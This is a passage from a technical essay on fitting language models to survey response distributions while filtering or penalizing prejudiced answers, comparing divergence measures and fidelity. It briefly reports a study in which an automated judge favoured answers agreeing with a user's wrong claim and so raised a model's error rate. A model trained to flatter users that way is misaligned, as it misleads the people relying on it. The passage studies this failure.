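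A developer training a model to answer on behalf of named groups needs a separate target for each group. SubPOP is built this way, with an equal number of training samples per group, so a filter on its targets would work within groups. Some of the problem remains because each group is defined by a single trait. The target for Southerners, for example, still pools Democrats with Republicans and Protestants with atheists. If these subgroups give harmful answers at different rates, filtering changes their relative weights in the target.

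The same arithmetic applies to answers longer than a letter. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a developer could block harmful tokens as they come up and rescale the rest. Kim and colleagues point out that this does not produce the filtered distribution. Suppose half of a model's answers begin with "They", and 80% of those go on to say something harmful, while answers that begin with "Everyone" never do. If the developer filters whole answers, 16.7% of the remaining answers begin with "They". If the developer instead blocks the harmful continuation as it comes up, the share stays at 50%, because the model has already written its first word. The two methods give the same result for single-letter survey answers.

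### When almost nobody is left

As the harmful mass grows, the filtered target rests on fewer people. This table assumes 1,000 respondents with equal weights. The last column gives the standard error, a measure of sampling noise, for an answer that makes up 62.5% of the filtered target:

| Harmful mass | Remaining shares multiplied by | Smallest KL(q‖p) | Respondents left | Standard error (percentage points) |
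|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.05 | 950 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 1.25 | 0.22 | 800 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 | 500 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 5 | 1.61 | 200 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 20 | 3.00 | 50 | 6.8 |
| 98% | 50 | 3.91 | 20 | 10.8 |

Removing up to about 50% of respondents hardly changes the sampling noise. If 98% are removed, only 20 of the 1,000 remain, so the true share of a remaining answer could easily be 45% or 80%. Those 20 may also not have meant what they ticked. If 20 of the original 1,000 respondents chose among the four answers at random, about ten would pick a harmless one. Those ten could make up half of the filtered target, and the model would then be trained on that target as if it represented the views of the population.

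Small groups run into this much sooner. Pew's Wave 82, one of the surveys in OpinionQA, had 2,596 respondents. By Suh and colleagues' figures, 0.9% of them were Hindu and 0.7% Muslim, or about 23 and 18 people. Sampling noise is large for such groups even before filtering. In Suh and colleagues' resampling test, the average Wasserstein distance was 0.089 for Muslims and 0.012 for white respondents. If a filter removed half the answers of an 18-person group, each of the nine remaining people would make up 11% of the target.

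If everyone gives a harmful answer, the formula divides zero by zero, leaving the filtered target undefined. The developer then has to drop the question, choose an answer without using the survey, or assign the removed mass to a refusal. Kruszewski and colleagues face a version of this problem when a model almost never finds a correct proof. They estimate the surviving share, 1 − m in the notation used here, from only four attempts per problem, and set a minimum of 0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero. This prevents the numerical error, but on a survey it would still allow the developer to multiply one person's opinion by 10,000. Requiring a minimum number of surviving respondents, perhaps 100, would be more sensible.

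### Zeros in the target and in the model

Filtering sets the target probability of each harmful answer to exactly zero, but a trained model can't match that. Language models compute probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every option a probability above zero. Kim and colleagues note that fine-tuning therefore never fully eliminates an answer. Training by forward KL also pushes a harmful answer's probability down less strongly as it nears zero. The derivative for that answer is q(a) − 0, where q(a) is the model's probability, so the push at 1% is a twentieth of the push at 20%.

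Forward KL from the filtered target to the model is still finite, because it averages only over answers that the target includes. It splits into two parts, as Kruszewski and colleagues show in a more general form:

KL(p′‖q) = −ln(1 − H(q)) + KL(p′‖q′)

Here H(q) is the probability the model still gives to harmful answers, and q′ is the model's distribution after the same filtering. The first part measures leakage, and the second measures error in the proportions of the acceptable answers. Less of one can offset more of the other. On the neighbourhood question, a model with perfect proportions that gives a harmful answer 3% of the time has a loss of 0.030. A model that never gives a harmful answer, but splits its answers evenly between "strongly disagree" and "disagree", has a loss of 0.032. Forward KL ranks the first model slightly higher, although the developer filtered the target to get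 something like the second.

The toy example with three answers shows a larger reversal. Kruszewski and colleagues compare the original model, which gives the rejected answer 34% of the time, with one that gives it only 10% of the time but gives one of the two correct answers 80% of the time. Forward KL is lower for the original model, at 0.42 against 0.57. They also score both models with a family of measures that runs from forward to reverse KL, and by the halfway point the original model scores worse, at 0.75 against 0.58.

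A developer who needs harmful answers to have exactly zero probability can remove them when the model answers. For a lettered question, the program sets the harmful letters' probabilities to zero and rescales the others. For written answers, Kim and colleagues draw from the trained model repeatedly until an answer passes a check. If harmful answers have 20% of the probability, this takes 1.25 draws on average, and if they have 95%, it takes 20. If the model matches the full survey, the accepted answers follow p′ exactly without any filtered training, and survey researchers can use the same model with the check turned off. However, the check has to recognize harmful opinions in free text, which is much harder than recognizing a letter. Training alone is not always enough for written answers either, since Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP, no model writing one token at a time can match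 certain filtered distributions in polynomial time.

Reverse KL, by contrast, is infinite for any model that gives a harmful answer even a tiny probability. Every softmax model does, so reverse KL is infinite whether a model gives harmful answers 20% of the time or 0.1%. The usual fix is smoothing, which replaces each zero in the target with a small number. For a model that still matches the unfiltered neighbourhood survey, reverse KL is 0.77 if the smoothed target gives each harmful answer 0.1%, 1.23 with 0.01%, and 2.15 with 0.0001%. Each tenfold cut in the smoothing value adds about 2.3 times the model's total probability of harmful answers, or 0.46 for this model. Lowering the smoothing value therefore works much like raising a penalty weight, and exact filtering is the limit as that weight goes to infinity.

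## Keeping the full target and adding a harm penalty

Instead of changing the survey target, a developer can keep all of it and charge the model for harmful answers. Training then minimizes

D(p, q) + λ · H(q)

where D is a measure of mismatch, H(q) is the model's harmful mass and λ is the penalty weight. With λ at zero, the best model matches the survey exactly. As λ rises, the best model gives fewer harmful answers and fits the survey less well. The choice of D determines how fast this happens and which answers gain the probability that the harmful ones lose. The solutions below assume that the model can produce any distribution at all, which real models can't always do.

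### Reverse and forward KL

Under reverse KL, the best distribution is

q(a) = p(a) e^(−λh(a)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p(a) e^(−λh(a)) over all answers. On the neighbourhood question with λ = 1, the formula multiplies the two prejudiced shares by 0.368, which takes them from 15% and 5% to 5.5% and 1.8%. Rescaling gives 57.2%, 34.3%, 6.3% and 2.1%, so the harmful mass is 0.084. To see why this is the best distribution, call it q*. The objective then equals KL(q‖q*) − ln Z, and only the first term depends on q. It is smallest, at zero, when q equals q*.

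*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) derives this solution for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chat models on people's preferences. There, the model's original distribution replaces the survey, and a reward that is low for offensive text replaces the penalty. A developer could therefore train a model on the full survey, then run ordinary reinforcement learning with that model as the reference point.

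They interpret the solution as Bayesian updating, with the original distribution as the prior and the reward as the evidence. More concretely, for a survey, we can draw answers from the full target, accepting every harmless answer and accepting each harmful one with probability e^(−λ). After a rejection, we draw again. The accepted answers follow q*. With λ = 1, a harmful answer is accepted 37% of the time, and filtering is the same procedure with that probability set to zero.

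Under forward KL, the best distribution is

q(a) = p(a) / (μ + λh(a))

where μ is the number that makes the shares sum to one. With a yes-or-no label, μ is the positive solution of μ² + (λ − 1)μ − (1 − m)λ = 0. For the neighbourhood question with λ = 1, μ is 0.894 and the harmful mass is 0.2/1.894, or 0.106. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, derives both solutions and shows how to convert a reward under one KL into an equivalent reward under the other. A forward-KL penalty of 10 on the neighbourhood question, for example, has the same effect as a reverse-KL penalty of about 2.6.

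The gap between the two widens quickly as λ grows:

| Penalty weight λ | Harmful mass, reverse KL | Harmful mass, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.8% |
| 100 | effectively 0% | 0.2% |

The penalty's gradient lowers a harmful answer's raw score with strength λ(1 − H)q(a), which shrinks toward zero as the answer becomes rare. Forward KL's gradient raises the score with strength p(a) − q(a), which instead approaches p(a), or 0.05 for "strongly agree". The two balance where q(a) = p(a)/(1 + λ(1 − H)), so once λ is large, halving the harmful mass requires roughly doubling λ.

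Under reverse KL, the upward push also fades as q(a) shrinks, because it is proportional to q(a) times a term that grows only with the logarithm of p(a)/q(a). Each extra unit of λ therefore divides the odds of a harmful answer by e, about 2.7, so harmful answers become exponentially rarer as λ grows.

Under forward KL, the harmful mass falls roughly as m/λ. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, in the notation used here, it is never more than m/λ. The paper treats this as a failing of forward KL because its aim is to stop reinforcement learning from concentrating a model on one strategy, and the bound shows that a large enough reward gap still does so. With a harm penalty, the goal is to concentrate the model on harmless answers.

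Under other measures of mismatch, the harmful mass falls at different rates as the penalty weight λ increases. The solutions listed in *EMA Policy Gradient* imply that it falls roughly as m/λ² under squared Hellinger distance. Under Pearson's chi-squared, it falls linearly and reaches zero at a finite weight, λ = 2.5 for the neighbourhood question.

Researchers have used both forward and reverse KL to train models on survey data. Suh and colleagues chose forward KL for SubPOP because it penalizes a model for underestimating any answer that people often give. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) also uses forward KL, in the form of cross-entropy. In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025), Huang, Li and Shao say their first training stage follows SubPOP's approach, but the loss they print is reverse KL.

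A penalty weight therefore can't be copied from one set-up to another. On the neighbourhood question, a weight of 5.5 would reduce the harmful mass to 0.1% with Huang and colleagues' loss, but only to 3.2% with SubPOP's. Reaching 0.1% with SubPOP's loss would take a weight of about 199.

Reverse KL also has a practical drawback on small samples. In a group of ten respondents, an answer that 5% of people give will be missing from the data about 60% of the time. Reverse KL is then infinite unless the developer smooths the target.

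### A softer filter

When each answer is labeled either harmful or acceptable, both KL solutions multiply the probability of every acceptable answer by one number and that of every harmful answer by a smaller one. "Strongly disagree" therefore stays five thirds as common as "disagree", as it does under filtering, and "agree" stays three times as common as "strongly agree". If two developers use different KLs but end with the same total probability on harmful answers, they have the same distribution.

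As λ grows, both solutions approach the filtered target. Kruszewski and colleagues prove this for reverse KL and give the exact gap. The total variation distance between the penalized distribution and the filtered target equals the remaining harmful mass, which is 0.084 at λ = 1 and about 0.00001 at λ = 10. Dymetman (2026) adds in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the forward KL from the filtered target also shrinks to zero, although the reverse KL stays infinite at every finite weight. On a single question with a yes-or-no label, filtering and the KL penalties therefore differ only in how much harmful mass they leave.

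The developer doesn't need to put the penalty in the training loss. Once λ is fixed, they can calculate the penalized shares from the survey (57.2%, 34.3%, 6.3% and 2.1%) and train on those with ordinary cross-entropy. If the model can fit them, it will produce the same shares as a model trained with the penalty.

Keeping the penalty in the loss matters more for questions that nobody has surveyed. A filter needs survey shares to delete, but the harmful mass depends only on the labels and the model's own answers. The developer can therefore add new questions about minorities, label their options, and penalize the model on them too, using the survey-trained model as the reference in place of p. The same method works for written answers if a classifier can score them, although the classifier introduces some error.

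### Graded scores

The methods differ more when some answers are more harmful than others. In the immigration example, the shares were 10%, 45%, 35% and 10%, in order from "let anyone come" to "prohibit". Suitable harm scores might be 0.3 for "strict limits", 1 for "prohibit" and 0 for the other two. With these scores and λ = 4, reverse KL gives 15.2%, 68.5%, 16.0% and 0.3%, and forward KL gives 14.4%, 64.9%, 18.5% and 2.1%. Both nearly remove "prohibit", the clearly harmful answer, and keep about half the share of "strict limits", the doubtful one.

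Forward KL is less sensitive than reverse KL to the difference between the two scores. Relative to the acceptable answers, reverse KL makes "strict limits" 3.3 times rarer and "prohibit" 55 times rarer, while forward KL makes them 2.7 and 6.8 times rarer. *EMA Policy Gradient* proves more generally that forward KL acts like reverse KL with a reward that stretches differences at the top of the scale and compresses them at the bottom. If a developer has scored the harmful answers carefully, the differences between those scores will affect the result more with reverse KL.

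For any fixed λ, a filter can reproduce the reverse-KL result by keeping a fraction e^(−λs) of each answer with score s. But raising λ does not produce the filter most people would want, which removes "prohibit" and leaves "strict limits" alone. At λ = 20, reverse KL has cut "strict limits" to 0.2%, and as λ goes to infinity, only the answers with the lowest score remain.

On a long scale, the harm penalty can leave a single answer. In the wife-beating example, 70% of people said "never", and the harm score rose evenly from 0 at "never" to 1 at "always". With λ = 5, reverse KL raises "never" to 90%, lowers the answer next to it from 8% to 5.9%, and lowers "always" from 2% to 0.02%. This seems sensible, since the meaning of answers near the bottom of the scale is less clear. With a very large λ, the target becomes 100% "never", just as under the strictest filter. Korbak and colleagues call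 this distribution collapse. They show that a model trained on reward alone puts all its probability on the highest-reward output, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

The exponential in the reverse-KL solution also magnifies mistakes in the scores. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) computed this kind of solution exactly for a model that chose between the correct answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer the user had claimed was right. The model was initially wrong on 3.1% of the questions. An automated judge preferred answers that agreed with the user, and applying its scores with a weight of 4 raised the error to 37.7%. Correcting the judge's scores on a well-chosen sample of answers lowered the error to 2.1%.

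A survey developer could make a similar mistake with a reverse-worded question, for example if a labelling script scores the neighbourhood question in the wrong direction and marks the two "disagree" answers as harmful. With λ = 4, the penalty would then raise the prejudiced answers from 20% to 93% under reverse KL and to 81% under forward KL, while a filter would raise them to 100%. The penalty distorts the answers less here, but its error may be harder to spot than the zeros a filter would leave.

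### Total variation and Wasserstein distance

Under total variation distance, moving one point of probability away from a harmful answer always increases the mismatch with the survey by one point and reduces the penalty by λ points. The best model therefore reproduces the survey distribution if λ is below 1 and gives no harmful answers if λ is above 1. If λ equals 1, removing any amount of the harmful probability is equally good.

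The measure also does not determine where the 20% should go. The total variation distance is 0.20 whether all of it goes to "strongly disagree", all of it goes to "disagree", or it is divided in proportion. The filtered target is one of many equally good solutions, and in practice the starting model and the details of training would determine which one training reaches.

Wasserstein distance does settle the destination, because probability moves to the nearest acceptable answer, which here is "disagree". The move from "agree" is one step and pays off once λ exceeds 1. The move from "strongly agree" is two steps and pays off only once λ exceeds 2. This table gives the best shares for the four answers, in order from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

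| Distance | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 54.3%, 32.6%, 9.9%, 3.3% | 59.2%, 35.5%, 4.0%, 1.3% | 61.7%, 37.0%, 0.9%, 0.3% |
| Forward KL | 53.8%, 32.3%, 10.5%, 3.5% | 57.2%, 34.3%, 6.3%, 2.1% | 59.2%, 35.5%, 3.9%, 1.3% |
| Total variation | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 50–70%, 30–50%, 0%, 0% | 50–70%, 30–50%, 0%, 0% |
| Wasserstein | 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 50%, 45%, 0%, 5% | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% |

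With the Wasserstein distance and λ = 1.5, the penalty perversely removes the milder prejudiced answer but leaves the share of the extreme one unchanged, because the extreme answer is further from the nearest acceptable answer. Graded harm scores fix this. If "agree" scores 0.5 and "strongly agree" scores 1, moving either one to an acceptable answer lowers the total loss once λ exceeds 2. A developer who divides the distance by the number of steps on the scale, as Santurkar and colleagues do, has to divide these λ thresholds by three.

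Above the threshold, the Wasserstein solution reassigns the prejudiced residents to "disagree", which is probably their second choice, and adds nothing to the most tolerant answer. But this approach requires an ordered scale, which not every question clearly has. A respondent who wants to prohibit immigration may not think of "strict limits" as one step away.

Total variation is also useful with graded scores because it turns them into a cut-off. As long as some answer has a score of zero, the best model removes every answer that scores above 1/λ and keeps the others at their survey shares or higher. In the immigration example, any weight λ between 1 and 3.3 removes "prohibit" and leaves "strict limits" unchanged, a result that neither KL penalty comes close to.

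Survey studies use KL divergence and Wasserstein distance more often as scores than as training losses. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) reports both. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that KL is inappropriate for agreement scales because it ignores the order of the answers. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, like SubPOP, trains with cross-entropy and scores the model by Wasserstein distance. If a developer adds a harm penalty to this setup, the loss will spread the removed probability across the other answers in proportion to their shares in the target, but the Wasserstein score would be better if all of it went to "disagree".

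### A cap on harmful mass

Most people would find it easier to say how often a model may give a harmful answer than to pick a value for λ. A developer can set a cap, c, and find the distribution closest to the survey among those with a harmful mass of at most c. If the survey is already within the cap, nothing changes. Otherwise, minimizing either KL shrinks the harmful answers in proportion until they total c and scales the others up to total 1 − c. With a 1% cap, the four answers to the neighbourhood question get 61.9%, 37.1%, 0.75% and 0.25%.

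The penalty weight then becomes the price of the cap, meaning the extra mismatch that the developer accepts for each further unit of harmful mass removed. The prices are

forward KL: λ = m/c − (1 − m)/(1 − c)

reverse KL: λ = ln( m(1 − c) / (c(1 − m)) )

For the 1% cap, they are 19.2 and 3.2. Dymetman recommends the same change in reinforcement learning, replacing an opaque weight with a target for the share of outputs that pass a check.

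A 1% cap also works in the town where 80% of residents want the minority out. A forward-KL penalty with λ = 1 left the harmful mass there at 55%, but the cap reduces it to 1% by raising λ to 79.8 under forward KL or 6.0 under reverse KL. During training, a program can find the required λ by raising it while the model's harmful mass is above the cap and lowering it while the mass is below.

For this to work, the developer has to cap harmful answers on each question separately. A cap on the average across questions results in a single penalty weight for all of them, which allows more harmful answers on the questions where more survey respondents gave them.

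### Penalizing only the excess

Someone who simulates survey respondents wants the prejudiced answers at their real frequency and objects only if the model exaggerates them. A one-sided penalty does this by charging for harmful mass above the population's share:

D(p, q) + λ · max(0, H(q) − m)

The full target p has no mismatch and no excess, so it is the best distribution for any λ. The penalty matters only when the model misses the target, in which case it determines which direction of error adds less to the loss.

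In the running example, forward KL alone is slightly lower for a model that exaggerates the harmful mass than for one that understates it by the same amount. With otherwise correct proportions, a model with a harmful mass of 25% has a forward KL of 0.0070, while one with 15% has 0.0090. Adding the one-sided penalty with λ = 1 raises the loss of the 25% model to 0.057 and leaves that of the 15% model unchanged. Such exaggeration does happen. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model to answer as a Russian, it gave "morally unacceptable" more than twice its real share.

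This variant needs a reliable value of m for every question and group. For a group of 18 people with a true harmful share of 20%, the sampling error is about nine percentage points, so the penalty would often start at the wrong level. The variant also doesn't help a developer who wants a chat assistant to stop giving prejudiced answers, because it leaves the full 20% in place.

### The unlikelihood penalty

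A third variant replaces the harmful mass with a logarithm:

D(p, q) − λ · log(1 − H(q))

The name comes from unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of unwanted text and which researchers have also used against toxic output. With forward KL and a yes-or-no label, the solution is unusually simple. The harmful mass is m/(1 + λ), which is 10% at λ = 1 and 1.8% at λ = 10. The whole distribution is

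q = (p + λp′) / (1 + λ)

where p′ is the filtered target. The penalty therefore averages the full survey with the filtered one, and λ = 1 weighs them equally. A developer could get the same result by training on both versions of the data, with λ copies of the filtered one for each copy of the original.

The leakage term in Kruszewski and colleagues' formula, −ln(1 − H), is the unlikelihood penalty with a weight of 1, so ordinary training on a filtered survey already includes this penalty.

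The logarithmic penalty is similar to the plain penalty when the harmful mass is low, but it grows steeply when most of the model's answers are harmful. In the town with 80% prejudiced residents, λ = 1 reduces the harmful mass to 40%, compared with 55% for the plain penalty. Because 40% is still far too high for a chat assistant, this variant also needs a larger weight where prejudice is more common.

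### When the model can't reach the best distribution

A model can easily fit any four shares for one question. But SubPOP trains one set of weights on thousands of questions and 22 groups, so a change that improves one answer may worsen another. The trained model is then a compromise, and a large penalty can push it far from the filtered target.

Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them valid. One imperfect model gives invalid outputs 7% of the time but has the right proportions among the valid ones. Another gives invalid outputs only 2% of the time but assigns 88% probability to an output that should have 36%. Their total variation distances from the filtered target are 0.07 and 0.54. By Dymetman's figures, the reverse-KL objective ranks the first model higher at low weights and the second higher once λ passes about 16. The ranking changes because the penalty for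 the five-point difference in invalid outputs grows in proportion to λ, while the penalty for distortion among the valid ones stays the same.

Dropping the distance term altogether makes this worse, because every distribution without harmful answers then has the same score, including one that puts all its probability on "disagree". Training on the penalty alone therefore does not favor the filtered target, even though a very large λ does when the distance term is kept.

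Kruszewski and colleagues measured a related trade-off with mathematical proofs. They started from a model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on about 10,000 problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The target in their main method was always the filtered one, with the wrong proofs removed, and they varied only the measure of mismatch. They then sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 held-out problems and recorded how often a single attempt was correct (precision) and how many problems had at least one correct attempt (coverage). For comparison, they also trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, with and without a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

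| Training method | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| Forward KL | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| A quarter of the way to reverse KL | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| Almost reverse KL | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO with a strong distance term | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO without a distance term | 70.0% | 81.0% |

Moving nearly all the way from forward KL to reverse KL raised precision by ten points but lost 13 of the 200 problems. Many problems of medium difficulty became easy, while some hard ones became unsolvable within 256 attempts. On one problem, the researchers looked at 16 proofs from each model, and all 16 from GRPO were the same. The gains in coverage over the starting model are much less certain, because 1.5 points on this test is only three problems.

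The GRPO run with a strong distance term corresponds, at least nominally, to λ = 10. Under the reverse-KL formula, this value should multiply the odds of a correct proof by about 22,000, so the trained model should almost always solve even a problem that the starting model solved once in a thousand attempts. Its actual precision was 60.7%. The run probably stopped far short of the optimum, because training lasted only 200 steps and the same model parameters had to work for thousands of problems. A survey developer can expect a similar shortfall, so measuring the trained model's harmful mass is more reliable than calculating it from the formula.

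This evidence is indirect and comes from one model and one task. If it carries over to surveys, the proofs that disappeared correspond to rare but acceptable opinions, and the wrong proofs that remained correspond to prejudiced answers. The loss of rare opinions should be milder for a question with four lettered options than for a proof, which can be written in countless ways. Kruszewski and colleagues note that looser adherence to the checker carries little risk in theorem proving but could be more concerning when developers use such methods to align a model with a policy on behaviour.

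## How faithful the resulting model is to the population

Filters and harm penalties both make a model's answers differ from the survey results. How much that matters depends on what the developer wants to preserve: the full results, including prejudiced answers; only the proportions among the acceptable answers, such as five residents who strongly disagree for every three who disagree; or the differences between groups, such as how much more tolerant younger residents are than older ones. A model can preserve one of these well and another badly.

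### Scores on the neighbourhood question

This table compares several models with the full survey, in which the four answers received 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The last column shows the total variation distance between each model's acceptable answers and the survey's (62.5% and 37.5%), after the harmful answers are dropped and the rest rescaled.

| Model | Harmful mass | Total variation | Wasserstein | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Error among acceptable answers |
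|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-KL penalty, λ = 1 | 10.6% | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.039 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Penalty set to a 1% cap | 1% | 0.190 | 0.356 | 0.429 | 0.181 | 0 |
| Filtered target | 0% | 0.200 | 0.375 | infinite | 0.223 | 0 |
| Harmful mass moved to "disagree" | 0% | 0.200 | 0.250 | infinite | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Uniform guessing | 50% | 0.300 | 0.750 | 0.244 | 0.311 | 0.125 |

The penalty with λ = 1 is closest to the survey on every measure, but mainly because it leaves about half of the prejudiced answers in place. With a 1% cap, the penalty scores almost the same as the filter on total variation and Wasserstein distance. Comparing the two methods is fair only at similar levels of harmful mass, so reporting a penalty's better fidelity without its harmful mass would be misleading.

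Whether the filtered target or the move to "disagree" is closer to the survey depends on the measure. The move to "disagree" is closer by Wasserstein distance, because that measure takes the order of the answers into account, while the filter is closer by reverse KL. Total variation distance is the same for both, and forward KL is infinite for both. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two. By that measure the filter is slightly closer, at 0.108 against 0.118 for the move to "disagree".

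Another strange result further up the table is that forward KL ranks uniform guessing above the 1% cap, although uniform guessing gives a prejudiced answer half the time. The cap makes each prejudiced answer 20 times rarer than in the survey. Forward KL multiplies the logarithm of 20, about 3, by the 20% of residents who gave a prejudiced answer, which adds 0.6 to the score. The higher probability of the other answers subtracts only 0.17.

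The right measure depends on the use. Wasserstein distance suits a survey researcher who wants the average position on the agreement scale, because the error in the average can never exceed it. Here the error equals the distance, so the filter shifts the average by 0.375 of a step and the move to "disagree" shifts it by 0.25. For someone who wants to know how firmly the tolerant residents hold their view, the relevant measure is in the last column, where the filter matches the population exactly.

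### Scoring a filtered model against its own target

A developer who filters the survey will probably also test against the filtered version, since it is the target in the data files. A model that learns it perfectly then scores zero on every measure, whether the filter removed 2% of the answers or 95%. A model that matches the real survey gets a total variation distance of 0.20 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.375 on the same test, so the more faithful model gets the worse score. The same happens if the developer calculates the penalized shares in advance and tests against those.

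Publishing m, the total share of harmful answers in the original target, mostly solves this. Total variation distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a model within 0.05 of the filtered target on the neighbourhood question, where m is 0.20, must be between 0.15 and 0.25 from the survey. Anyone who knows m can calculate this range without the original shares.

Averaging over many questions can also hide the loss. On the scale SubPOP seems to use, which here divides distances by three, the filter's Wasserstein distance of 0.375 becomes 0.125. That is more than the trained Llama-2-7B's average error of 0.106. But if the developer filters one question in twenty, and each loses this much, the average rises by at most about 0.006. This is a fifth of the survey's own sampling noise and too small to notice, so the filtered questions need to be scored separately.

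### Differences between groups

In the earlier example with two age groups, half of the older residents and a tenth of the younger ones gave harmful answers. The total variation distance between the two groups is 0.40. Filtering within each group reduces it to 0.27, and a forward-KL penalty with λ = 1 reduces it to 0.35. The 40-point gap in harmful answers falls to 24 points under the penalty and disappears under the filter, so the filtered model cannot be used to study how prejudice varies with age.

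Filtering can also turn a small difference between groups, whether real or sampling noise, into a large one. Suppose 90% of each of two groups give a harmful answer, and the other 10% split between two other answers, 8% to 2% in one group and 2% to 8% in the other. The groups are nearly identical, with a distance of 0.06. After filtering, they split 80–20 and 20–80, and the distance is 0.60. The penalty with λ = 1 raises the distance from 0.06 to 0.19.

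A good overall score does not rule out such problems, even when nobody has edited the target. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a South Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 74 respondents and had it predict the others' answers. They then checked whether traits such as age, education and trust in intuition had the same relationship to telling true claims from false ones in the predictions as in the real answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their best model scored 0.85 overall but only 0.40 among conservatives. There were just 215 conservatives, and the 95% interval for their score runs from 0 to 0.65, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Choi and colleagues call the subgroup gaps suggestive.

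A model can match the population's share of each answer on every question and still be wrong about which views go together. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in which neither describing a persona nor fine-tuning reproduced the correlations between answers to different questions in the World Values Survey. None of the scores in the table above would detect this error, because each measures one question at a time.

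### Chat models already lean towards the approved answer

Several studies have compared ordinary chat models with survey respondents on sensitive questions. They measure the effects of general post-training, including safety training, not those of a filter or a harm penalty on survey targets. They are still useful because many developers will start from a chat model, and they give some idea of how large such distortions can be.

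Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, collected 406 questions from three large surveys and a study of risky choices. They sorted the questions into six categories, such as harm aversion and social desirability, and ordered each question's options from least to most benevolent. They then gave models the demographic details of real respondents and had the models answer as those people. The main measure is the difference between the model's average position and the human average (model minus human), divided by the number of options.

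Across 18 models, the average shift was 0.066 on harm aversion, 0.059 on social desirability and close to zero on emotional softening, the tendency to give emotionally gentler answers. The paper's results table lists 23 models rather than 18; all 23 shift in the benevolent direction on social desirability, and all but one do on harm aversion. By the same formula, filtering the neighbourhood question produces a shift of 0.094, and the penalty with λ = 1 produces 0.044. So on harm-aversion questions, the typical chat model is already off by an amount between these two, without any edits to a target. The comparison is rough because the study averages over many questions, including some with no prejudiced option.

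The evidence that post-training causes the shift comes from Qwen2.5, a family of open models. Instruction tuning raised the average bias at four of the five sizes tested. The researchers could not tell which part of post-training was responsible, and the training recipes for closed models are not public.

Li and colleagues also rewrote the personas for three models to make them antisocial, self-interested and tolerant of harm. The models' answers still did not fall below the human average on social desirability, prosociality or harm aversion. They conclude that the models have lost some ability to imitate less benevolent people. In their next experiment, they also asked the model to answer each question as an unspecified survey respondent, then divided the persona's answer probabilities by the square root of these default probabilities and rescaled the results. For Qwen3-32B, this brought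 all six category averages close to the human ones. "Lost" may therefore be too strong, because the less benevolent answers were still in the model's probabilities. However, a correct average does not show that the whole distribution was right.

In principle, the same division would partly undo a harm penalty, because the penalty lowers the odds of a harmful answer under every persona. Division could not restore an answer whose probability a program had set to exactly zero.

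Chapala and colleagues found larger distortions on fewer questions. They gave three chat models 5,441 profiles based on respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a survey of US voters, and asked ten questions about topics such as refugees, gay marriage and gun regulation. For nine of the questions they identified a socially desirable answer. They then measured how far the model leaned towards it compared with the real respondents, on a scale from −1 to 1:

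| Model | Average lean towards the desirable answer | Average size of the gap, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.224 | 0.314 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.117 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +0.187 | 0.198 |

On an ordered question, this measure divides the shift in the average by the length of the scale, so filtering the neighbourhood question would score +0.125. The untreated models were off by about that much or more. But errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the averages, especially for Llama-3.1-70B, whose answers supported gay marriage less often than the human respondents' did.

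Political leaning is also a confound, because the desirable answer was the more left-leaning one on all nine questions. A model biased toward left-wing answers would therefore produce the same pattern as one biased toward socially desirable answers. The two questions that divide left and right least, on drug addiction and gender roles, ought to help separate these explanations, but GPT-4.1-mini's results on them conflict.

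Asking what "this respondent" would think, along with more neutral wording, reduced the average gap by 0.065 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.050 for GPT-4.1-mini, but increased it by 0.043 for Llama-3.1-70B. Only the reduction for Llama-3.1-8B was clearly distinguishable from zero across questions. A fidelity score therefore depends on the prompt's wording as well as the model, so a developer comparing a filter with a penalty should use the same prompts for both.

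In some experiments, the models reverse a human bias rather than weaken it. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used factorial survey experiments, in which respondents judge descriptions of people or situations, and researchers vary the details to estimate the effect of each one. Humans mostly showed the expected biases against marginalized groups, while instruction-tuned models often favoured those groups. A simulation using such a model would get the direction of discrimination wrong, which is worse for most research than getting its size wrong.

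Prompting more strongly for prejudiced views may not fix this. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that personas drift back to socially normative answers, and that pushing harder for a distinctive role can produce stereotyped or toxic caricatures.

### When removing safety training makes predictions worse

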